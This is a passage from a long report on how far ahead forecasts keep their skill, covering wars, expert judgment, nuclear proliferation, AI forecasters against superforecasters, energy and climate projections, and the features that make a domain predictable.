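Of 100 such wars, we would expect about 32 to kill more than 10,000 people, ten to kill more than 100,000, three to kill more than a million and one to kill more than 10 million. The 99 smaller wars would kill about 10 million people in total, so the largest would probably kill at least as many as the rest combined. If the largest war hadn't happened yet, a historian would calculate an average of about 100,000 deaths per war, less than half the average after it.

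Economic growth tends to return to an average that forecasters can estimate, but in this example the average keeps jumping as new wars occur. Forecasters can still estimate the chance that a war will exceed a given size, but they can't predict with any confidence how many people will die in all wars over the next 20 years, because the total depends mostly on whether one very large war happens.

Yearly scores for forecasts of conflict deaths depend mostly on how violent the year was. Mittermaier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99998 between their model's yearly scores and the total number of deaths. A bad score in a year such as 2022 is therefore weak evidence of a bad model, and researchers have to compare models within the same year.

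### How long a peace must last to count as a trend

There have been few very large wars between states since 1945. People who see this as a lasting change have to show that it isn't just a run of luck. If large wars start at random at a constant rate, the chance of none in t years is

chance of no large war = e^(−t ÷ average gap between large wars)

If such wars start 50 years apart on average, an 80-year peace has a 20% chance of happening by luck. The chance falls below 5%, a common threshold for statistical significance, only after about 150 years, or three times the average gap. A decline in such wars therefore takes longer to detect when they are already rare.

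The computer scientist Aaron Clauset ran a more realistic version of this test in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using the dates and sizes of wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In models where the underlying risk never changed, peaceful periods like the one after 1945 were not unusual, nor were violent periods like the one that included both world wars. Clauset estimated that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

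Nuclear weapons or trade may have reduced the risk of a large war, but the record of wars alone is too short to confirm this or rule it out. A forecaster who wants to claim that the risk has fallen needs other evidence, such as how leaders behaved in crises that could have led to war.

### Are the data at fault, or the subject?

Researchers disagree about why conflict is so hard to predict. Some blame flaws in data and models, many of which Mittermaier and colleagues list. Governments may misreport economic and social figures, local data are often missing or late, and journalists cover only some of the violence. Wars are also rare, so models have few examples to learn from. On this view, better data and methods will extend the skill horizon.

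Others think the nature of conflict itself limits prediction. In 2017, Chadefaux questioned whether conflict is systematic enough to predict, and the political scientists Cederman and Weidmann called for more modest expectations in *Predicting Armed Conflict: Time to Adjust Our Expectations?* They argued that political violence is complex and the conditions behind it keep changing, so past wars may be a poor guide to future ones. Very similar situations can also lead to war in one country and peace in another.

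That last fact fits both views. The outcome may depend on luck, such as whether an assassin succeeds, or on something that outsiders can't see, such as a general's plans. A government preparing an attack will usually try to hide it, so a war may be almost certain to its planners and a surprise to everyone else. In that case the information exists, but collecting more public data may never reveal it.

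Bazzi and colleagues' results are some of the best evidence for a limit on prediction, because poor records can't easily explain their models' failure to predict new outbreaks. But their models looked a year ahead, and signs of an outbreak may appear only weeks before it. A stronger test would give models equally rich data every week and check whether they could predict outbreaks one month ahead. Success would suggest that the earlier models lacked timely information, while failure would strengthen the case for a limit.

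Repeated competitions could also help show whether there is a fixed limit on predicting outbreaks, if organisers kept the questions the same and scored new outbreaks separately. It would be evidence against a limit if skill rose as data and methods improved, and evidence for one if many teams using very different data stopped improving at about the same level. The two VIEWS competitions can't settle this, because teams predicted changes in deaths in one and the number of deaths in the other.

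If old models fail because the causes of war have shifted, as Bowlsby and colleagues suggest, a model trained only on recent years should do better than one trained on the whole record. If both do equally badly, the causes may not have changed much, and outbreaks may depend on luck or on information that neither model has. Very few new wars start in a few years, so researchers would need a long time to tell these explanations apart.

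## How well people and AI systems judge the distant future

Statistical models of conflict are fitted to years of monthly death counts. Many questions about the future have no such record, so a person or AI system has to weigh the evidence and estimate a probability. Researchers have scored the accuracy of these estimates from experts, hobbyists and AI systems. Most of the tests cover forecasts made months or a few years ahead, and one small study covers forecasts made 25 years ahead.

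### Experts at one to five years

The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked specialists political and economic questions, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The result is popularly summarized as experts doing no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues restated a finding from Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or simple base rates, when predicting changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. This doesn't mean that specialists did no better than chance, because both comparisons are much harder to beat than random guessing, which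 would be right one time in three on a question with three options.

Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked, and the rate of decline depended on the region, the period and the subject. In a 2015 book, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which people often cite as a limit on forecasting. In a check for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that the original figures showed a smaller decline than that phrase suggested. They compared forecasts for one or two years ahead with forecasts mostly for three to five.

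### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 some longer-range questions, the last of which came due in 2022. Forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 group specialized in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in borders and secession.

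Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. He wanted questions that were harder than whether Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb, but easier than who would be US president in 25 years. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Share that happened | "No change" | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
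| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three lead times, proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

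The base rate is a demanding reference forecast here because it is the share of events that actually happened, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997. Measured against it, the proliferation specialists' skill at 25 years was about 50%. Skill on borders was about a third at 5 and 10 years and little more than a tenth at 25.

Error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons, at about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. The rising number of events doesn't explain the difference, because the base rate's error grew by the same amount on both subjects, 0.08 between 5 and 25 years.

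Specialists on nuclear weapons were better than non-specialists at judging which countries would go nuclear within 25 years. They gave the countries that did an average chance of 72%, against 52% from non-specialists, and the countries that did not 9%, against 13%. Specialists were wrong in 23% of the cases where they put the chance above 50%, and non-specialists in 45%.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed to build a nuclear bomb is well understood, while the causes of border changes are less clear. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

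### How much the 25-year test can bear

All the successful nuclear forecasts concern India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test that favours the specialists treats 126 combinations of country and lead time as independent, but the 25-year period contains the 10-year one, and most of the countries appear in both 1988 and 1997. The evidence for the specialists' advantage is therefore weaker than the test implies.

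Forecasters could also answer only in steps of ten percentage points, with instructions to round down to zero when the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, since someone who answers 0% for a 4% risk can expect a score of 0.040, compared with 0.038 for answering 4%. But it hides whether specialists could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one, which matters a great deal when the event is a catastrophe.

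Forecasters also worked fast, at about one country a minute, which probably made their scores worse than they could have been.

The specialists still did better when Tetlock and colleagues scored only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, and when they then added other countries of real concern. These checks tested whether the specialists had done better only by ruling out easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil. The specialists also did better when the team scored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb.

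The specialists' good record would not have held up if there had been a nuclear war. The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and specialists gave lower estimates than the others. If someone had used one by 2007, the specialists' average error score on that question would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others. Forecasters with good records from calm years earned them partly by expecting calm.

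Tetlock and colleagues conclude only that skilful long-range forecasting is possible on some subjects, which some sceptics had denied. They don't claim that experts can generally forecast 25 years ahead, and they concede that they picked favourable questions from a fairly calm period. They propose that sceptics and optimists design the next study together and state beforehand how much each possible result would change their minds.

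They also extended the error curves beyond the data. On these extended curves, proliferation specialists would still beat a constant 50% forecast after a century, while border forecasters would only match it soon after 50 years. These projections are weak evidence, because a constant 50% forecast is easy to beat for rare events and the curves are based on only three lead times.

### Adding up risk over time

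Long-range questions often ask whether something will happen at least once before a certain date. If the chance is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in T years is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^T

The term (1 − f)^T is the chance that T years pass without the event, where f is the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance that the event happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

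When an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, people tend to misjudge its chance over a century in one of two ways. Some add the yearly chances and answer 100%, and others repeat the yearly figure and answer 1%. Over a decade, adding gives nearly the right answer, but repeating the yearly figure is already badly wrong.

| Period | Correct chance at 1% a year | Adding | Averaging | If the yearly risk is either 0% or 2% |
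|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 25 years | 22% | 25% | 1% | 20% |
| 50 years | 39% | 50% | 1% | 32% |
| 100 years | 63% | 100% | 1% | 43% |

The last column is for a forecaster who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance over a century falls to 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero. So an answer below the formula's result isn't always an error, since the forecaster may be unsure of the rate or believe that the risk will change.

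In the 25-year study, forecasters' answers for 10 and 25 years differed by an average of 8 percentage points from what the formula implied and 10 points from what simple addition implied. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their answers too little for the longer periods. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

Forecasts of nuclear war show the same pattern. Specialists gave an average chance of 5% over 10 years, 11% over 25, 29% over 50 and 40% over 100, which all imply a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.7%. The other forecasters gave 13%, 18%, 30% and 42% for the same periods, which implies a yearly risk that falls from 1.4% to 0.5% as the period lengthens. Averaging forecasts from people who disagree would produce some of that fall even if each person used the formula correctly, for the reason in the table's last column.

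### Why distant questions can look easier

After the 2005 study, Tetlock's team ran the Good Judgment Project, a tournament of short-term questions about world events. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance at telling which events would happen. The best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, were clearly better than chance, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing.

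This may mean that superforecasters lose accuracy slowly, but the two figures come partly from different questions, because most of the forecasts covered one to six months and only questions that stayed open for over a year could have a forecast at 375 days.

PredictionBook is a website where hobbyists record predictions and later mark them right or wrong. Across 47,548 predictions, the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for those less than a year ahead, 0.149 for those three to five years ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. Taken at face value, these scores mean the distant future was easier to predict than the near future.

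The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose a site has two kinds of question, close contests and far-fetched events, and that both get harder with distance:

| | Up to a year ahead | More than a year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on close contests | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Average score on far-fetched events | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Share of questions that are close contests | 70% | 30% |
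| Average score on all questions | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The overall score improves with distance, even though forecasters do worse on both kinds of question, because the distant set contains more far-fetched events that are easy to dismiss. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Researchers can avoid it by following the same questions as their dates approach, or at least by comparing forecasts for each group of questions with that group's own reference forecast.

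On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the combined forecast of all users was less accurate on more distant questions, as one would expect. It scored 0.151 (lower is better) on questions due to be resolved in less than a year and about 0.17 on those further away.

On both platforms, events happen less often than people predict, and the gap grows the further ahead they predict. On PredictionBook, a rough correction fitted to the more active users turns a stated 80% into about 74% for events less than a year away and about 58% for events more than five years away. The correction didn't work well on new predictions, so the exact figures deserve little trust. A handful of users also made most of the predictions. Still, there is some reason to lower the figure when a striking development is said to be 80% likely within a decade.

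### Social scientists against simple rules

Igor Grossmann and other researchers ran two tournaments to test whether social scientists have an advantage in predicting social trends. They published the results as the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. Social scientists received past data on trends such as life satisfaction, political polarization, ideological preferences, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast these trends for each month of the following year. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made forecasts using newer data.

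The organisers compared the social scientists' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple rules: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the simple rules or the public. Those who did better had studied the subject, worked in teams from several disciplines, used simpler models or relied on past data.

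The tournaments covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when social scientists' usual knowledge may have been least useful. The Living Library's *The limits of expert judgment* gives the organisers' account of a second paper with the same finding, also from the pandemic. The experts might have predicted better in a calmer year, though a forecast of "no change" would have done better too. The comparison with the public is more troubling, because the public faced the same pandemic without the experts' training.

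Nuclear proliferation specialists forecast more accurately than other well-educated people over 25 years, but social scientists did not forecast better than the public over one year. Expertise seems to help much more when it includes knowledge of the particular case, such as which governments are enriching uranium, than when it consists of general theories of behaviour.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

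AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary yes-or-no questions. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still put superforecasters ahead on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with them. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

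ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from data series, such as share prices, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on those by May. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often need judgment about a single event. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, made by superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work together and update regularly. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a weakness.

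A second objection is that the AI systems are given the current market price on market questions. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it was nearly copying them. Dominus (2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none reliably beat the price after allowing for the number of entrants. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median, so the humans had not shown an advantage over the market either.

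Metaculus offers a more current comparison because its professionals answer new questions in each tournament. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, although the four highest-ranked individual forecasters were all human.

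None of this shows how well AI systems predict events ten years ahead. A system joins ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after its makers submit it, so the July results mostly concern events weeks or months away. Metaculus's tournament questions are also short-term. Testing systems on old questions could cover longer periods, but their training data may include the outcomes.

Within short periods, how AI systems compare with markets depends on the lead time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tracks the Brier scores of both as events approach. Several leading models were more accurate than market prices when the event was far off, but market prices reflected breaking news faster and were more accurate by the end. This suggests that models are good at using general knowledge, which is most of what anyone has at long lead times.

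Long-range advice also tends to involve conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a government adopts a policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement, but thought in November 2026 that the systems still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions.

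### When more capable models do worse

Scoring forecasts on a yes-or-no question can miss serious errors in the size of the predicted outcome. Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 cases a week, and two forecasters predict the weekly figure ten weeks ahead. Both give a 60% chance of 500 cases, but the first gives a 40% chance of 5,000 and the second gives a 40% chance of 500,000. Their forecasts are identical on whether there will be more than 2,000 cases, so if the outcome is 500, both get a Brier score of 0.16. The continuous ranked probability score, which covers the whole range of outcomes, is 720 for the first forecaster and about 80,000 for the second.

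In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models are more prone to errors like the second forecaster's. They gave models reports from simulated games of Freeciv, in which computer players build rival empires, and asked for ranges for quantities such as an empire's treasury or population at seven lead times. They ranked 28 models by general capability and by accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67 at the shortest lead time, where more capable models tended to forecast better, and −0.42 at the longest, where they tended to forecast worse. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was 0.45.

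More capable models detected accelerating growth sooner and raised the high end of their forecast ranges, but those estimates were far too high when growth collapsed. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before an intervention, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62. When growth was steady and then crashed in the same way, the correlation was 0.61, so a crash alone didn't make more capable models forecast worse.

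The best real-world evidence comes from measles in the United States before the vaccine, because Merrill and colleagues used every season with adequate data from 1928 to 1962, not just those with a dramatic collapse. More capable models tended to forecast more accurately two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64) but less accurately 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The researchers found the same reversal for COVID-19, house prices in the 2000s and hyperinflation, but they chose those cases knowing the trend had broken. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal.

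Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct tests. In a forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 considered the possibility of a currency reform in its written reasoning, but its median forecast was still about seven million times too high.

These correlations have wide margins of error, and newer models have since overtaken the strongest one in the study, Claude Opus 4.6. Greater capability may eventually fix the fault, but it hadn't among the models tested, and the reversal in the games was stronger (−0.56) for models with their usual reasoning switched on. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which would let it check for the same fault in the systems that now match superforecasters.

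## Which features make a domain predictable for longer

Forecasts of population, the economy, elections, technology and war go wrong at different speeds and for different reasons.

| Quantity | How error grows | How far skill reaches | What carries it | What usually breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country populations | 5% at 5 years, 17% at 30 | Still beats "recent growth continues" at 30 years | People already born | Fast falls in fertility, sudden migration |
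| Quarterly output growth | Levels off within quarters | About 2 quarters, against the average | Persisting conditions | Recessions |
| Year-on-year inflation | Levels off after a year or two | About 3 quarters, against the average | Quarters already known | Energy prices |
| US presidential vote share | 3 points on the last day, about half a point more 86 days out | No measured limit; very little 300 days out | Party loyalty | Late swings, polling errors |
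| Technology costs | Range for solar modules spans a factor of 4 at 10 years, 10 at 20 | No measured limit; hindcasts stop at 20 years | Steady improvement | Changes of trend |
| Technology adoption | Small at first, large by the halfway point | No measured limit | Imitation, falling prices | Wrong ceiling or start date |
| Conflict deaths | Jumps with each large war | Up to about a year, against simple rules | Wars already under way | New wars |
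| Spread of nuclear weapons | Brier score rises 0.002 a year | 50% skill at 25 years (specialists, against the base rate) | Visible weapons programmes | No clear case since 1988 |
| Border changes | Brier score rises 0.005 a year | Just over 10% skill at 25 years, against the base rate | Long-running disputes | Wars and secessions |

Only a few of these rows are comparable. The rows on nuclear weapons and borders use the same kind of forecaster, the same score and the same reference forecast. Output growth and inflation were judged by the same test, but the inflation figure covers a whole year, part of which the forecaster already knows. Population forecasts were compared with the assumption that recent growth continues, while economists' forecasts were compared with an average, so the table doesn't show that population is 60 times as predictable as output. Some of the horizons are also just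 the longest ones studied, and the forecasts still had skill at that point.

The way errors change as forecasts reach further ahead is easier to compare across domains than their size, because it doesn't depend on units. Errors in growth rates level off, errors in population and technology costs keep growing, and errors in conflict deaths jump.

### Stocks that turn over slowly

A stock is something that builds up over years and wears out slowly, such as a population or a country's buildings. If owners replace 5% of a country's buildings each year, a forecaster who is completely wrong about next year's replacements is wrong about only 5% of all the buildings.

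Evidence from energy demand supports this idea. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the long-range projections the agency has made since 1994 with what happened. It finds that energy use changes slowly partly because cars, appliances and industrial machines are expensive and last a long time. The table shows how far the projection errors typically were from their average.

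| Years after the first projected year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Electricity sales | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Coal use | 5% | 21% | 41% |
| Price of imported crude oil | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.9 | Factor of 2.2 |

A long-lived stock of equipment helps a forecaster only if people keep using it in the same way. Coal and nuclear power plants both last for decades, but EIA's projections of the electricity they would generate missed by 49% on average for coal and 4% for nuclear. Nuclear plants run at a high and steady rate, while cheap shale gas took business from coal plants, and many closed early.

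Fertility also changes slowly, but forecasters have misjudged it for decades. A 2015 forecast of "no change" in Singapore would have been nearly right after one year and 43% too high after ten. The number of women of childbearing age is a stock, but the number of children each has is not, and nothing forces it to stop falling. Forecasters were also slow to accept the evidence, a habit that *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) calls "assumption drag", a term from demography.

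A domain can be stable without being easy to forecast. Tetlock and colleagues included a subject in their 25-year study only if between 5% and 25% of cases changed over the period. Nuclear status and borders both met that condition, but forecasts about borders lost accuracy much faster. When change is rare, "no change" is usually right, and the forecaster's task is to identify the few exceptions. Boylan (2015), in *Toward a more precise definition of forecastability*, also distinguishes stability from forecastability in business data, and argues that forecastability should mean the range of errors that forecasters can achieve in the long run.

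### Errors that cancel

If a total has n equal parts with independent errors, its typical percentage error is that of one part divided by √n. For example, if a country has 100 equal regions and a forecaster's errors about them are independent and typically 10%, the national total will typically be about 1% wrong. But if part of each region's error comes from a cause that affects them all, and that cause alone would produce a typical error of 5%, the error in the total is √(5² + (10² − 5²) ÷ 100), or about 5%. Adding more regions would hardly reduce this error.

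World population can be predicted further ahead than the population of a single country, since many of the errors in country forecasts cancel when the forecasts are added together. Adding forecasts together doesn't help in the same way with conflict deaths, because one war can kill more people than all the others combined.

Errors in the parts of a total sometimes cancel only by luck. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* examines projections made between 1982 and 1998 and finds an average error of just 0.1% in total energy use five years ahead. On average, the projections were 5.9% too high for industry and 4.5% too low for transport. These lasting biases happened to offset each other, but they did not keep doing so. Of the projections that EIA reviewed in 2022, 83% of those for industry and 79% of those for transport were too high. The average error for total energy use, ignoring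 direction, was 9.2%.

### A stable process with a long record

A longer record gives a better estimate of a trend, as long as the trend doesn't change. Many of the technology cost records that Farmer and Lafond used had only 15 or 20 points, too few to test a forecasting method on one technology alone, so they pooled 53 technologies and assumed that all followed the same kind of random process.

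The price of coal is a counterexample with a much longer record. That record shows how much the price moves but no trend, so the best forecast is still no change.

Solar deployment grew regularly enough for a simple extrapolation to beat the IEA's 2021 baseline, but expert forecasts were repeatedly too low. The EIA's projections of American solar generation were wrong by 46% on average, and most were too low, though the percentage is large partly because solar started from almost nothing. Past data were useful for predicting solar growth over those years, but the models used them badly. A poor forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a subject is unpredictable, unless simple rules did badly too.

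### Ceilings and floors

A limit on a quantity keeps forecast errors from growing indefinitely. If 90% of households own a device, a forecast that ownership will stay at 90% can't be more than 10 points too low. Knowing the limit also helps early in adoption, when the data don't yet show where ownership will level off. The output of an existing nuclear power station is easier to predict because it can't exceed the plant's capacity and is usually close to it.

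The useful limits come from physics or arithmetic, such as the fact that adoption can't exceed 100% of households. Limits that forecasters have only assumed are dangerous. Examples are the floor that energy modellers set for solar costs and the two children per woman at which demographers expected fertility to settle. A false floor does more harm than none, because it leads forecasters to predict the end of a trend that is clear in the data.

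### Reactions and feedback

People's reactions can invalidate a forecast most quickly in financial markets. Kay (2003), in *economic forecasting will never be an exact science*, argues that the euro would not have fallen from $1.17 to 81 cents and then recovered if people had reliably known about these movements in advance. Forecasts of electricity demand have less effect on behaviour, because few people switch on more lights after reading one. R-bloggers' *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* describes these forecasts as potentially highly accurate.

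Elections fit this pattern less neatly. Parties read the polls and change their campaigns in response, yet polls taken almost three months before a US presidential election are nearly as informative as the last ones, possibly because both sides react and their efforts partly cancel out. Reactions ruin a forecast when they push mainly in one direction, as when every trader wants to sell.

Self-reinforcing feedback can make small early differences grow, which helps explain why viral posts and wars are hard to predict before they start.

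But solar power also has this kind of feedback, between sales and costs, and the cost of modules has followed a fairly steady trend for decades. Feedback that works at a roughly constant rate produces steady percentage growth, which forecasters can extrapolate. Feedback makes prediction harder when the outcome depends on whether a process gets going at all, or on which of many similar competitors gets ahead first.

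### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster can also predict further ahead by assuming some of the causes instead of predicting them. An unconditional forecast of global temperature has to predict both emissions, which depend on politics and economic growth, and how the climate will respond to them. A conditional forecast takes the emissions as given and predicts only the climate's response.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures up to 2017, or up to the end of the projection if that came sooner. Ten were consistent with the observed rate of warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed rates included zero. Of the rest, four predicted too much warming and three too little.

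They then allowed for errors in the inputs. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7, so a model's response to a doubling is roughly

implied warming = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Hausfather and colleagues calculated this for each projection and for the real world, and 14 of the 17 projections were now consistent with observations. They also gave each projection a skill score against a forecast of "no change", using the ratio of typical errors, not squared errors. A score of 0.69 therefore means the projection's error was about 31% as large as that of the "no change" forecast.

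| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| UN climate panel's first report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The average didn't change because the correction made some projections more accurate and others less accurate. Hansen and colleagues' middle scenario, which they thought the most plausible of three, predicted 54% too much warming. Its forcing rose 27% too fast, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (gases used in refrigeration, among other things). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's climate responded about 21% too strongly, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. The error in forcing accounts for a little more than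 half of the excess warming.

The 1970 models were right partly by accident. They assumed that the air warms at once, but the oceans absorb heat and delay the warming, so the models responded too strongly to forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low and offset the first error. Someone who checked only the temperatures would have trusted these models too much and Hansen's too little.

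"No change" was a reasonable baseline for the earliest projections, since scientists in the 1970s thought that the world had been cooling for decades, but it is a weak one for projections published in the 1990s, when a forecaster could have extended the recent warming. The correction also works poorly when the assumed input is very different from the real one. Hansen's lowest scenario assumed roughly constant forcing after 2000, and the correction lowered its skill from 0.66 to 0.28.

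Energy forecasts can be split in a similar way, because energy use equals economic output multiplied by energy used per unit of output. O'Neill and Desai did this for the projections that EIA had published since 1982. Projections of total energy use 10 to 13 years ahead were off by only about 4% on average, but projected output was more than 15% too high and projected energy per unit of output was more than 15% too low. If both errors are exactly 15%, the product is 1.15 × 0.85, or about 0.98, so the total is only about 2% too low. They found no sign that projections of either part had improved over the two decades.

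This split is less clear-cut than the one for climate. Energy per unit of output is energy use divided by output, so a projection that gets energy use right but overestimates output will underestimate energy per unit of output. The second error follows from the first, so it is not evidence of a separate fault.

The main source of error can also change with lead time. O'Neill and Desai describe Huntington's study of oil price forecasts made in 1980, which were two to three times the actual price by 1990. In the first half of the decade, the errors came mainly from inputs such as economic growth and new oil supplies. By the late 1980s, they came mainly from models that underestimated how much demand responds to price.

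EIA's projections are conditional in another way, since they assume that current laws stay in force and that temporary policies expire on schedule. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that this made projections of wind and solar power too low, because Congress repeatedly extended their tax credits, and projections of energy use too high, because of new efficiency rules. EIA also publishes alternative cases with different assumptions, but outcomes sometimes fall outside their range. In some years, American gas production exceeded even the projection that assumed unusually plentiful oil and gas.

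Conditional forecasts are most useful to people who control the input. A government deciding on a carbon tax needs to know how the climate would respond to each emissions path. But a city designing a sea wall needs to know how far the sea will rise, and even a perfect conditional forecast wouldn't reduce its uncertainty about emissions.

### Were these features picked in hindsight?

It is easy to explain why something was predictable after seeing that it was. Six features that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and the table at the start has only nine rows, so some combination would probably fit even if none of the features mattered. Researchers also already had the scores when they explained that nuclear programmes are easier to predict than borders because engineers understand bombs.

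Forecasters have drawn up similar lists for other purposes, which makes it less likely that the features here were chosen purely in hindsight. The list in *Why does forecasting fail?*, a text on demand forecasting that credits the statistician Rob Hyndman, includes how well people understand the causes, how much data they have, and whether the forecast can affect the outcome. But it also includes whether the future resembles the past, which nobody can check in advance.

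Researchers can already measure in advance how much information past data hold about the future. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, scored the early part of 47,992 monthly series this way and then had three models forecast the next 18 months. For two of the models, typical errors were 29% and 37% lower on the highest-scoring tenth of series than on the lowest-scoring tenth. The third model, which repeats the value from a year earlier, seemed to do worse on high-scoring series, probably because the error measure divides every model's errors by this model's past errors.

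The score is of little use for judging any single series, because it explains only 1 to 2% of the variation in how the series rank by accuracy. It ranks series only within one collection, so it can't show whether wars are more predictable than births. The 18-month horizon is also short.

A direct test of the six features would need two teams. The first would rate many quantities on each feature and publish a predicted ranking of their skill horizons. The quantities should be ones nobody has yet evaluated, such as hospital beds per person or the number of working farms. The raters should not know how the quantities have changed, which rules out famous cases such as solar power. The second team would run the same hindcasts on all the quantities, with the same reference forecasts. If forecasts didn't keep their skill for longer on quantities with more of the features, the list would be wrong.

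Testing forecasts against the real future would be cleaner but slower, and some forecasts can become impossible to score. Open Philanthropy points out that an agency may stop measuring a variable reliably before a long-range forecast comes due. Teams would need to choose statistics that are likely to still be measured reliably, and agree beforehand on a substitute for each one.

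## AI capabilities: how forecasts have fared

AI capability has no natural unit such as people or dollars, so a forecaster must first choose something to measure. Whatever the measure, forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Those who extended a trend have usually been off by months, while experts and tournament participants have usually been off by years or decades, although the groups rarely answered the same question.

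### The length of task a model can complete

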